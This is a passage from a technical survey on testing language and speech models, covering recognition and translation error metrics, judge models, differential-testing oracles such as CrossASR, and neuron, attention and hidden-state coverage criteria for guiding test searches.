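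Formatting differences can count as word errors even when the system has recognised the speech correctly. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, point out that transcribers have to choose between "three thirty" and "3:30", or "wanna" and "want to". Testers usually standardise the reference transcript and the system's output before comparing them. Lau and colleagues, for instance, put everything in lower case, removed punctuation except apostrophes, and spelled out numerals and abbreviations.

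In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) tested how well word error rate matches people's opinions. They showed 119 people a correct English transcript next to two machine transcripts and asked which of the two was better. The annotators were unanimous on about half of the 1,000 comparisons. In those, they preferred the transcript with the lower word error rate 75% of the time. Character error rate, the same calculation on letters instead of words, matched their choice 86% of the time.

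An earlier experiment in French suggests one reason for the gap. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that word error rate agreed with unanimous human choices in 63% of cases, gave both transcripts the same score in 23%, and gave the worse one the better score in 14%. Ties matter to a search because it has to choose between candidates. On a five-word command, word error rate changes in steps of 0.2, so many different mutations will get the same score.

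### BLEU drop and semantic distance

Translations need a different measure, because a good translation may share few words with the one a person wrote. BLEU, long the standard measure for machine translation, counts how many of the output's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the human translation. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

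The factor b lowers the score when the output is shorter than the human translation and is 1 otherwise. The BLEU drop is the score for the model's output on the seed minus the score for its output on the mutated input.

Suppose the target model translates a French review as "the waiter was kind and the soup was hot", which matches the human translation exactly and gives a BLEU of 1. A typing error in the French then makes it write "cold" instead of "hot". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the human translation are now 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, so BLEU falls to 0.86, a drop of 0.14. If the error had instead changed "kind" to "friendly", the shares would have been 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and BLEU would have fallen to 0.60, a drop of 0.40. The harmless synonym lowers BLEU nearly three times as much as the mistranslation, only because "kind" is in the middle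 of the sentence and belongs to more of the sequences. Such distortions tend to average out over thousands of sentences, but a search scores one sentence at a time.

Semantic distance is meant to compare meanings instead. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the correct text and the model's output, so a larger number means a bigger change. In the French experiment, the best version agreed with people 90% of the time and the worst 59%, depending on which model supplied the embeddings and how the tokens were combined. In the English study, the best semantic distance was not significantly better than plain character error rate.

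Semantic distance also has the same weakness as the embedding filters, because words with very different consequences can have similar embeddings. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" heard as "depart at fifty". Ellis and colleagues tested this on real conversations. Two clinicians read 298 wrongly transcribed remarks by patients and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Measures based on meaning were best at separating dangerous errors from harmless ones, and word-sequence measures such as BLEU were worst, but no family of measures separated them reliably.

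### Scores from a judge model

A judge model is a language model that reads the correct text and the target model's output, then assesses the output. It can use context, so it may detect that "fifty" matters in a train time. Testers have asked judge models for several kinds of answer.

The judge may pick the better of two transcripts or give a single transcript a score. In the French experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with unanimous human choices 94% of the time, slightly more often than the best semantic distance. *WAXAL* (2026), which introduces a collection of speech in African languages, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning a transcript kept. On 99 transcripts in Akan and Amharic, its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of native speakers and differed from them by 0.14 on average. Such ratings are good enough to compare two recognisers over many recordings, but when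 a search prefers a candidate scoring 0.45 to one scoring 0.50, the difference may be noise.

Graded labels are easier to interpret. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had judges sort transcripts into "identical", "useful", "bad" and "incomprehensible". They had no human labels of this kind, so they could only check the results against semantic distance, which has the flaws a judge is supposed to fix.

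Ellis and colleagues did have human labels. They automatically improved the judge's instructions using part of their data, then tested the judge on 50 remarks it had not seen. The judge matched the clinicians' agreed label in 90% of cases, while the two clinicians' own first answers matched it in 94% and 80%. With only 50 cases, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be between 82% and 96%. The result also covers only one judge, tuned for one task.

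High agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of transcripts are fine, a judge that always answers "fine" agrees with people 90% of the time and never finds a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that always answers "fine" gets 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

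In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used test, the judge with the highest kappa had 85% raw agreement with people but a kappa of only 0.51, and the other judges showed similar gaps. Part of the gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. One model ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one task still needs to be checked on another.

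Repeating the question does not reveal whether a judge is biased by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found two judges that nearly always repeated their verdicts but were clearly influenced by which answer came first. The more biased of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time when it was shown every pair in both orders. Other judges give different verdicts when rerun on the same answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran a judge repeatedly on 29 tasks and found that it took 11 runs on average before the majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

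Errors like these matter more in a search than in an ordinary evaluation. A search tries thousands of candidates and keeps those with the worst scores, including those whose bad scores are the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this effect with judges of harmful output, where methods that tried many candidates accumulated false alarms.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation a judge needs. GATAS, the search inside a speech generator, ran its target model about 5,000 times per sentence, and a judge would have had to score every transcript. Lu and colleagues avoid this by using a large model only once, to help label training examples, and then training a small model to predict the score. The small model is fast and always gives the same score for the same input.

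Unlike an error rate, their scale also weights errors by their effect. An error scores about 0 if it changes only the wording, 1 if it changes how a listener takes the remark but not the outcome, and 2 if it changes the outcome, with intermediate steps for borderline cases. The worst error sets the transcript's base score, and the number of errors adds less than a third of a point. The small model therefore learns from scores in which a dozen trivial errors never outweigh one wrong departure time.

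### Deciding whether an output is wrong

A score measures how far an output is from a standard, but an oracle has to supply the standard and determine what counts as a failure. Testers of language and speech models use three oracles.

The simplest check is to compare the output with the correct label or transcript and count a mismatch as a failure. This catches any mistake on the inputs it covers, but somebody has to supply the answers.

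A metamorphic relation needs no label, because the tester compares the model's outputs before and after a harmless change. But if a speech recogniser transcribes a word incorrectly in the clean recording and makes the same error with traffic noise added, the outputs match and the test passes.

Differential testing checks whether several systems built for the same task disagree on an input. It works on unlabelled, unaltered inputs, but the other systems have to be reasonably good, and they may disagree only because the input is unclear.

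### CrossASR and its successors

*CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) applied differential testing to four speech recognisers, using synthetic speech. In the sentence "they can be consulted without difficulty", the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed "consulted" as "controlled".

CrossASR counted this as a failed test for DeepSpeech only because at least one other recogniser transcribed the sentence correctly. It records a successful test for each recogniser that gets the sentence right. If all four get it wrong, CrossASR marks all four tests as indeterminable, since the voice may be at fault. It thus judges each transcript against the original sentence and uses the other recognisers mainly to check whether the test was fair.

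The researchers converted 20,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings to audio with four text-to-speech programs, then ran all the audio through four speech recognisers. This gave 320,000 tests, 80,000 for each text-to-speech program.

| Text-to-speech program | Failed | Successful | Indeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17.0% | 13.9% | 69.1% |
| ResponsiveVoice | 16.3% | 12.6% | 71.1% |
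| Festival | 7.4% | 5.3% | 87.3% |
| eSpeak | 1.3% | 0.5% | 98.2% |
| All four | 10.5% | 8.1% | 81.4% |

More than 81% of the tests were indeterminable. CrossASR requires an exact match, so a single wrong word in a long parliamentary sentence makes the transcript count as wrong. The best voices produced the most failures because their audio was more often clear enough for at least one recogniser to get every word right. The number of failures therefore depends on both the voice and the recogniser.

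The rule produced few false alarms. A native English speaker checked 395 of the 33,618 failed tests and rejected 12, or 3%. In one, the synthetic voice had said "reduces" instead of "produces". In another, the recogniser had written "tax payers" for "taxpayers", which is not a recognition error. Lau and colleagues later reported far more false alarms with synthetic speech, but they tested whether a failure would recur with a human voice, whereas the native speaker here judged whether the recogniser had wrongly transcribed audio that a person could understand.

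This caution makes CrossASR discard real failures. In the researchers' example of an indeterminable test, a person understood every word of a sentence about farmers losing income, but all four recognisers made mistakes, such as transcribing "estimates" as "at the mates". Sentences that every recogniser gets wrong are probably among the most useful to a developer, and this oracle can't report them.

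CrossASR also guides its testing in a simple way that doesn't use coverage. After each hour of testing, it trains a small language model on the results so far to predict which of the remaining sentences will cause failures, and tests those first. Over five hours, this raised the number of failures found with Google's voice from about 666 to 1,567, and with eSpeak's from 44 to 656.

*CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021), the next version, improved the choice of sentences. It used a stronger predictor, let the predictor choose from a larger pool, and carried untested sentences over to the next hour instead of discarding them. In five hours with one voice, the number of failures found rose from 1,532 to 1,934.

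Adding a fifth recogniser, Wav2vec2, to the comparison raised the number of failures found in the original four from 1,934 to 2,268, although those four had not changed. Wav2vec2 correctly transcribed some sentences that the other four had all got wrong, so tests that had been indeterminable now counted as failures. Failure counts from differential testing are therefore comparable only if the same systems took part in each test.

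A third tool, *ASDF* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to fuzzing. It mutates the sentences that caused failures, for example by changing the tense or by finding a new sentence with a word that sounds the same as the misheard one. It then synthesises the results as speech and tests again. Text mutations are safer here than in tests of language models, because the synthetic voice reads the mutated sentence, so that sentence is the correct transcript even if its meaning has changed. The extra round increased the number of sentences that caused failures by 22.3% on average. Testing more sentences of any kind would also have found some more failures, so the figure doesn't show how much the mutations themselves contributed. ASDF also counts which speech sounds occur most often in the misheard words, which gives developers a clue about what to fix.

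### A graded score for the search and a verdict for the report

Most candidates tried during a search don't make the model fail. If the search used only the oracle's pass-or-fail verdict, it would treat a candidate that lowered the model's confidence from 98% to 55% the same as one that left it at 98%, and it wouldn't favor the first for further mutation. A graded score shows when an input is partway to causing a failure, as the successive checks did in the program that crashed on "bad!".

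Developers reading the results need a threshold for counting an input as a failure, because a list of inputs with an average lost probability of 0.3 may not contain a single wrong answer. The choice of threshold can determine the result. GATAS, for example, has a 98% success rate that counts any change in the transcript. One way to base the threshold on meaning is to ask a judge only whether a transcript keeps what the speaker intended. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) does this with a yes-or-no question, swapping the order of the texts and combining several rounds to make the answer more stable.

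Averages can hide the worst failures because these are usually few. Suppose two recognisers each transcribe 100 recordings of equal length with an average word error rate of 3%. One makes an occasional mistake in most of the recordings. The other transcribes 97 perfectly and gets every word of the remaining three wrong. Aksënova and colleagues recommend also reporting the standard deviation and high percentiles such as the 90th, 95th or 99th. Of these three percentiles, only the 99th would reveal the second recogniser's failures, because its 90th and 95th are both 0.

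Percentiles don't help when the errors are concentrated in a particular kind of word. Aksënova and colleagues describe a voicemail recogniser that has an error rate of 3% but gets every phone number wrong. Users would almost certainly prefer one with an error rate of 3.5% that gets the numbers right. To find such a fault, a tester has to think of phone numbers beforehand and compute a separate error rate for them.

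## Measuring which neurons and attention heads a test set exercises

Besides scoring each input, a search checks whether it made the target model do anything new. To measure this coverage, a tester divides the model into units, decides when a test counts as having covered a unit, and reports the share covered so far. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ren and colleagues use, for a test set T and a set of units U:

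coverage(T) = (1 / |U|) × Σ φ(u, T)

The sum runs over every unit u in U. A unit can be a single neuron, a range of one neuron's activations, a group of neurons in a layer, or a link between neurons in neighbouring layers. In most criteria, φ(u, T) is 1 if at least one input in T covers the unit and 0 if none does. Coverage then lies between 0 and 1, and adding an input never lowers it.

### Counting neurons and ranges of activation

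The neuron coverage that Pei and colleagues introduced has one unit per neuron, and an input covers the neuron if its activation exceeds a threshold. It is meant to show how much of what the network has learned the tests have used. Take a made-up network of four neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and three test inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
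| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers only neuron 1, so coverage is 1/4. Input B covers neurons 1 and 2, which raises coverage to 2/4. Input C covers the same two neurons as B and adds no coverage, so a search guided by neuron coverage would discard it unless it caused a failure.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed a finer count called k-multisection neuron coverage. The tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. The range between them is then cut into k equal sections, and each section is a unit:

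k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

This criterion is meant to check that the tests exercise a neuron's whole normal range, not only its high end. Suppose all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and k is 4, so each range has four sections and there are 16 units in total. Input A reaches one section of each neuron, for a coverage of 4/16. Input B raises neuron 2 to 0.6, which adds one section and brings coverage to 5/16. Input C adds two more because neuron 1 falls below its top section and neuron 3 rises above its bottom one. Coverage is then 7/16, and the search keeps C.

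Ma and colleagues also wanted to know whether tests push neurons outside the range seen in training, which they call the corner-case region. Neuron boundary coverage has two units per neuron, one below the range and one above it. Strong neuron activation coverage has only the upper one:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed below their range + neurons pushed above it) / (2 × number of neurons)

strong activation coverage = neurons pushed above their range / number of neurons

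If neuron 2 had never exceeded 0.58 on the training data, input B would cover that neuron's upper region. Boundary coverage would then be 1/8 and strong activation coverage 1/4.

Top-k neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered once it has been among the k most active in its layer, on the theory that these neurons matter most to what the layer does. If the four neurons form one layer and k is 2, input A covers neurons 1 and 4, while B and C each cover 1 and 2. Coverage is 2/4 after A, rises to 3/4 after B, and stays there after C. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers. In this example, the count is one after A and two after B, and it stays at two after C because C repeats B's pattern. Neither measure requires a threshold or training data.

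To see whether such counts change when a test set includes inputs designed to cause failures, Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 test images for LeNet-4, a small classifier of handwritten digits. With images from one attack, JSMA, k-multisection coverage (with k = 10,000) rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and strong activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7%. They inferred that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But doubling the test set with images of any kind could also have raised coverage.

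Their results for another attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, suggest the opposite. This method fools a classifier with very slight changes, and 10,000 of its images left strong activation coverage at 13.5%. Evidently, an input can make a network fail without pushing any new neuron to an extreme.

### Measuring the spread of a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to counting neurons one by one. Neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, and a neuron below the threshold still affects the output. Their criterion, neural coverage or NLC, treats the layer as the unit and measures how widely its activations spread. It starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons i and j, where a is a neuron's activation, ā is its mean over the test set, and E is the average over the test inputs:

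c_ij = E[(a_i − ā_i)(a_j − ā_j)]

When i and j are the same neuron, this is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values for each layer l, divides by the square of the number of neurons m in that layer, and sums over the layers:

NLC = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) Σ_i Σ_j |c_ij|

NLC is meant to catch unusual inputs that boundary coverage would miss because they stay within each neuron's normal range. It is also meant to respond when neurons vary together in a new way. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of sections.

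But NLC can fall when the test set grows. In the four-neuron example it is 0 for input A alone, 0.0100 for A and B, and 0.0081 for all three. Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, and C is close enough to the earlier inputs to pull the average down. Even a record activation can do this. If a neuron has produced +10 and −10, its variance is 100, and a third input that takes it to 11 lowers the variance to about 94. In general, a new value at distance d from the mean of n earlier values lowers their variance σ² when:

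d² < σ² × (n + 1) / n

(Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which hardly matters for a large test set.)

Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem, so their program ignores any input that would lower NLC. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that the result then depends on the order of the tests. If A, B and C run through the four-neuron network in that order, the program ignores C and reports 0.0100. If the order is B, C and then A, the program keeps all three and the value rises from 0.0039 to 0.0081. Kim's team ran the same images through image classifiers in 20 random orders. The lowest NLC was up to 10.4% below the highest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and up to 4.2% below it on a simpler collection.

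Kim and colleagues also object that NLC has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it to a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. In their experiments, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little influence. Adding up absolute values also discards information about which neurons vary together. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the activations fill. They concede that the determinant takes longer to compute and would not stop the value from falling.

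Yuan and colleagues' main evidence for NLC comes from comparing test sets that they ranked by diversity. In one comparison, they ran a recurrent network that classifies film reviews on 17,500 real reviews and on a set ten times as large, which they made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. NLC rose by about 1,280 on the real reviews and by 133 on the shuffled ones. K-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose more on the shuffled reviews, by 5.3 percentage points compared with 1.9 on the real ones.

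Yuan and colleagues count this in NLC's favour because the real reviews are more diverse. Kim and colleagues reply that inputs that look repetitive to a person may be diverse to a network, so nobody can say which order is right. Either way, a search guided by k-multisection coverage would have found plenty of "new" behaviour in scrambled text, which is another reason to check that candidates are valid before measuring their coverage.

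### Links between neurons

Causality-aware coverage measures how many of the possible links between neurons in neighbouring layers a test set exercises. As Ren and colleagues describe it, a program runs the whole test set, then applies a statistical test to each link to see whether the second neuron's activation still depends on the first's after discounting the influence of other neurons. Coverage is the share of links for which the test finds this dependence. The criterion is meant to detect inputs on which neurons influence one another in unusual ways, even if each neuron's activation looks normal.

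Tracking the links between neurons takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 1,000 neurons followed by another of 1,000 has a million links. Ren and colleagues limited the computation by examining three layers of each model. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) left this measure out because it took hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage.

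### Neurons and tokens in a transformer

Researchers devised most of these criteria for image classifiers, where a neuron has one activation per input. In a transformer, a tester has to decide what counts as a neuron and which tokens to measure.

Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention heads and of the small networks, which gives BERT in its usual size about 65,000 neurons. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) instead count as a separate neuron each number in the hidden state at each word position and each attention weight, which sets how much one token draws on another. For texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives BERT about 1.3 million neurons from hidden states (the paper gives 0.1 million, but its own multiplication comes to 1.3 million) and 2.4 million from attention weights. Coverage of 60% therefore means very different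 things in the two studies.

Most of these units have little to do with any particular task. Sekhon and colleagues therefore train a mask that picks out the words and word pairs that matter to the target model's predictions, and they count only the corresponding units. They used the resulting criterion, MNCOVER, to discard tests that covered nothing new, which shrank their test sets by 64% on average. The mask may have contributed little to this reduction, because for most of the mutations they tried on BERT, the version without a mask discarded almost exactly the same share of tests.

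Coverage also grows at different rates in different parts of a transformer. When Zhou and colleagues ran 1,500 ordinary queries through Pythia-12B, an open language model, they covered 53% of the neurons in its attention layers but 93% of those in the feed-forward networks between them. A single figure for the whole model would hide that difference. Activations in Llama 2 also tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones, so neurons in late layers pass a fixed threshold more easily.

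Thresholds don't carry over between models either. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.1 for the smallest of their four models, OPT-125M, and 50 for the largest, Gemma 2 27B, because typical activations were so different. Top-k coverage avoids this problem because it only ranks neurons within a layer.

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all the tokens of the input. This gives a stable figure for texts of any length, but it can hide a brief response. If a neuron reaches 0.9 on a misspelt word and 0.1 on each of nine other words, its average is 0.18, which is below most thresholds. Zhou and colleagues instead take their main measurements at the last token of the query, where the model can draw on everything before it.

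A third option is to record activations while the model generates its answer and count a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold on any token. This detects neurons that activate only briefly, but longer answers give each neuron more chances to pass. A neuron with an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold on each token has an 87% chance of passing it at least once in 200 tokens.

The same choices arise for a transformer speech recogniser, which processes short slices of sound instead of text tokens. Averaging over a whole recording would mix the speech with any silence around it. The formulas would work on such a model, but the experiments described here tested them only on images or text.

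### The cost of counting

Neuron coverage needs one yes-or-no entry per neuron, and k-multisection coverage needs k of them. NLC needs an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 16.8 million for a layer of 4,096. Yuan and colleagues found that test searches using the published code for earlier criteria spent over 80% of their time computing coverage, mostly because the code looped through neurons one at a time. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

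The training data is a bigger obstacle for large language models. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all depend on the range of each neuron's activations in training. Zhou and colleagues ruled out all three because running the full training data through a large model would take too long. Storing the hidden states for just 8,000 queries, 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

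A tester who only wants the ranges doesn't have to store all this, because a program can keep a running minimum and maximum for each neuron. But it still has to run the model on all the data, which outside testers rarely have. Ranges estimated from a small sample would be too narrow, so ordinary inputs would count as corner cases. Ren and colleagues could use these criteria because they fine-tuned each model on a specific task, such as sorting news stories, with a training set of manageable size.

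### Too little novelty and too much

Saturation affects transformers as well as image classifiers. Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage on sets of 5,000 texts that the models classified correctly:

| Threshold | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.25, a search on BERT that started from these texts would never find new coverage, so it would store nothing. Raising the threshold leaves more coverage to find, but the tester has no independent way to know which threshold separates meaningful activity from noise.

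*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) mentions two other remedies for saturation, dividing each neuron's output more finely and counting combinations of neurons. Finer division slows saturation because one input reaches at most one section of each neuron's output, so a test set needs at least k inputs to cover all k sections.

Both remedies can go too far. When Zhou and colleagues recorded only the most active neuron in each attention layer of Llama 2, their 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns. A search using this measure would store every input it tried and gain no guidance. A useful criterion has to treat some inputs as new and others as repeats, and the right setting depends on the model, the layer and the size of the test set. Some testers avoid the problem by counting concepts in the inputs instead of neurons.

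### LeCov's nine criteria

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines four criteria for attention heads, three for neurons and two for the model's uncertainty, all designed for models that write text one token at a time. Its lead author is not the Xie of DeepHunter.

| Criterion | What a test has to reach |
|---|---|
| Mean attention | A new section of the range for the average of a head's output |
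| Variance attention | A new section for how widely the head's output spreads |
| Kurtosis attention | A new section for how much of that spread comes from extreme values |
| Skewness attention | A new section for how lopsided the output is |
| Instant hyperactive neuron | A neuron that passes a threshold on at least one token |
| Instant top-k neuron | A neuron among the k most active in its layer on at least one token |
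| Frequent hyperactive neuron | A neuron that passes the threshold on more than r tokens of one answer |
| Entropy | A new section for the model's uncertainty about the next token |
| Likelihood | A new section for the average probability of the output |

An attention head produces a list of numbers at each step, so the first four criteria summarise the list with one statistic and divide that statistic's range into k sections. For a statistic κ and the set of attention heads H, coverage is:

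attention coverage = (Σ over heads in H of sections that κ reaches) / (k × |H|)

The neuron criteria adapt neuron coverage and top-k coverage to a series of tokens. The frequent-activity criterion is meant to identify neurons that influence a whole stretch of the answer. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and is high when many of them are about equally likely. Xie and colleagues included the last two criteria because earlier research had linked a model's uncertainty to the quality of its answers.

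The target models were Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama. Three of the datasets, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, contain factual questions, and an untrue answer counts as a failure. The fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, contains the beginnings of texts for the model to continue, and a toxic continuation counts as a failure. Judge models classified the outputs as failures or passes.

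Xie and colleagues first checked whether coverage increases with the variety of the tests. They generated each set of 1,000 tests from 100 TruthfulQA questions in one, two, three or all of the dataset's categories. Coverage nearly always rose with the number of categories. On the smaller Llama 2, going from one category to all of them raised instant top-k coverage from 0.19 to 0.32 and skewness coverage from 0.09 to 0.19. Instant hyperactive coverage had much less room to rise, going from 0.91 to 0.996.

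### Using LeCov to choose tests

In the next experiment, the researchers ranked existing tests by their coverage under each criterion and selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They compared these selections with random selection and with three methods that rank tests by the model's output probabilities (DeepGini, MaxP and Margin). The paper reports the results as errors, so lower is better, but it doesn't explain what the errors measure. On the toxicity data, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are identical, which can happen only if each test's error is 0 or 1. That figure is probably the share of selected tests that did not produce a failure.

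Frequent hyperactive coverage did well on Vicuna, with average absolute errors of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.48 on the three sets of questions. On the last set, NQ-Open, random selection had an error of about 0.56, and the entropy and likelihood criteria did clearly worse, with errors of about 0.67. On the toxicity data, all three neuron criteria had errors of about 0.95 on Vicuna, compared with about 0.84 for random selection and about 0.80 for kurtosis attention.

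Xie and colleagues recommend starting with the attention and neuron criteria, since at least one criterion usually beat the earlier methods. But it is easier to pick the best of nine criteria after seeing the results than before. The toxicity results show that even a criterion from the recommended groups can do worse than chance when the task changes.

### Using LeCov to guide a search

The guided search follows the usual loop. It mutates a question by replacing a word with a synonym, deleting, inserting or swapping words, or adding punctuation. It then queues the new question only if the question adds coverage and the model doesn't fail on it.

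The success rate, averaged over the four datasets and nine criteria, was 76% on the smaller Llama 2 and 49% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 57% and 43% for the three baselines. One baseline was the same search, except that it queued inputs at random. The other two, AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA, were evolutionary searches designed by another team. Instant hyperactive coverage guided the search best in six of the eight model-dataset pairs. On NQ-Open with Llama 2, it reached 86%, compared with 60% for the random version, 66% for AutoDAN-GA and 70% for AutoDAN-HGA.

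The random version is the fairest comparison, because it differs from the guided search only in which inputs it keeps. The gap of 26 percentage points is large, but some of the reported failures are probably false alarms, because the published procedure does not check whether a mutated question still has the same answer, or any answer. Deleting a random word from a trivia question can remove the name it asks about. A search that stores more inputs and keeps editing them would accumulate more of these damaged questions.

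It is also odd that instant hyperactive coverage was the best guide, because it seems to have had little room to increase. Xie and colleagues' first experiment did not record coverage at the start of the guided search, but tests made from a single category of TruthfulQA questions already covered between 83% and 91% of the neurons, depending on the model, and tests made from all the categories covered at least 97%. In the DeepHunter experiment on ResNet-20, a search guided by a criterion this close to saturation stopped storing inputs and found no failures. Instant top-k coverage left far more of the model to explore, yet it was usually a worse guide.

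One possible explanation is that the last few uncovered neurons respond only to very unusual questions, so the criterion stores few inputs but good ones. Another is that longer answers give each neuron more chances to pass the threshold and the model more chances to write something untrue. In that case, the search may have been collecting questions that provoke long answers, which a tester could find by counting words in the answers, without looking inside the model.

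The stored inputs may also have mattered very little. In the published procedure, a question leaves the queue when the program picks it, and only mutated questions that add new coverage enter. Under a nearly saturated criterion, few would enter, so most tests would be only an edit or two away from an original question. The procedure also doesn't require the model to answer the original question correctly, and a model with 7 billion parameters gets many trivia questions wrong without any mutation. Recording the failure rate on the unedited questions, the length of the answers and the number of inputs each criterion stored would help separate these explanations.

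## Measuring the hidden states of recurrent language and speech models

Before transformers became dominant, many language models and speech recognisers were recurrent networks, and several teams designed coverage criteria for them that track how the hidden state changes with each word or slice of audio. The tools described here, DeepCruiser, DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test, appeared in 2018 and 2019 and are now mostly of historical interest. RNN-Test searched for both adversarial inputs and new coverage, on text and speech, and its published figures can be used to check how much the coverage contributed.

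### Why neuron coverage fitted badly

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, first tried ordinary neuron coverage on a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. The model has two layers and reads ten words at a time, so it has only 20 neurons if each layer's hidden state at each step counts as one. Four or fewer inputs were enough to cover them all, even with a threshold of 0.5. With no uncovered neurons left to target, a search guided by neuron coverage alone produced no adversarial inputs.

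Counting each number in the hidden state as a separate neuron gives far more neurons but doesn't necessarily help. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019; not the Huang behind AEON) did this for a film review classifier in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Reviews with a single label, together with their mutated versions, already covered 100% of the neurons. The threshold of 0 probably contributed, because the numbers range from −1 to 1 and any text will push many of them above 0.

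Variation in input length also makes coverage harder to measure. A tester can "unroll" a recurrent network, treating each time step as another layer, and then apply a criterion meant for layered networks. But as Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Cruiser*, longer recordings then produce more layers, so the number of units to cover changes with the input. If the tester ignores the time steps instead, they cannot distinguish two sentences that activate the same neurons in a different order.

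### Turning hidden states into a map

DeepCruiser builds a simplified map of a recurrent network's hidden states and measures how much of the map the tests cover. Du and colleagues built such maps for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser.

1. The program runs training recordings through the model and stores the hidden state after each slice of sound. The resulting series of states is called a trace. DeepSpeech's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and a fifth of the training data produced about 90 billion numbers in total.

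2. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the directions along which the stored states differ most. The program keeps each state's position along the first three and discards the rest.

3. It cuts the range of each direction into equal intervals, which divides the space into boxes. Ten intervals in three directions make 1,000 boxes, of which the training recordings visited 553. With 100 intervals there are a million boxes, and the recordings visited 263,106. All the hidden states in one box now count as a single abstract state.

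4. It records a transition each time the model goes from one box to the next, or stays where it is, and estimates how likely each transition is:

P(s → s′) = moves from box s to box s′ / all moves out of box s

DeepCruiser also sorts inputs into boxes and estimates these probabilities separately for each input box. The 2019 version, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues), leaves the inputs out, so its map is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next hidden-state box depends only on the current one.

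The two basic criteria compare the tests with the training data:

state coverage = training boxes that the tests visit / all boxes visited in training

transition coverage = training transitions that the tests make / all transitions made in training

Suppose the training data visited boxes A, B, C and D and made five transitions: A to B, B to C, C to B, C to D and B to D. A test recording that goes through A, B, C and D covers all four boxes but only three of the five transitions. A second recording that goes through A, B and D visits no new box, so a search guided by state coverage would discard it, even though its transition from B to D is new and raises transition coverage to 4/5.

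Both tools also have a boundary criterion for boxes that were never visited in training but lie within a set number of steps of a visited box. DeepStellar can weight each box or transition by how often it occurred in training, or reverse the weights to favour rare ones.

The size of the boxes matters a great deal, because boxes that are too large merge different behaviour and boxes that are too small make every recording look new. With three directions and five intervals, the recordings "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" shared 71% of the boxes that either visited and 64% of their transitions.

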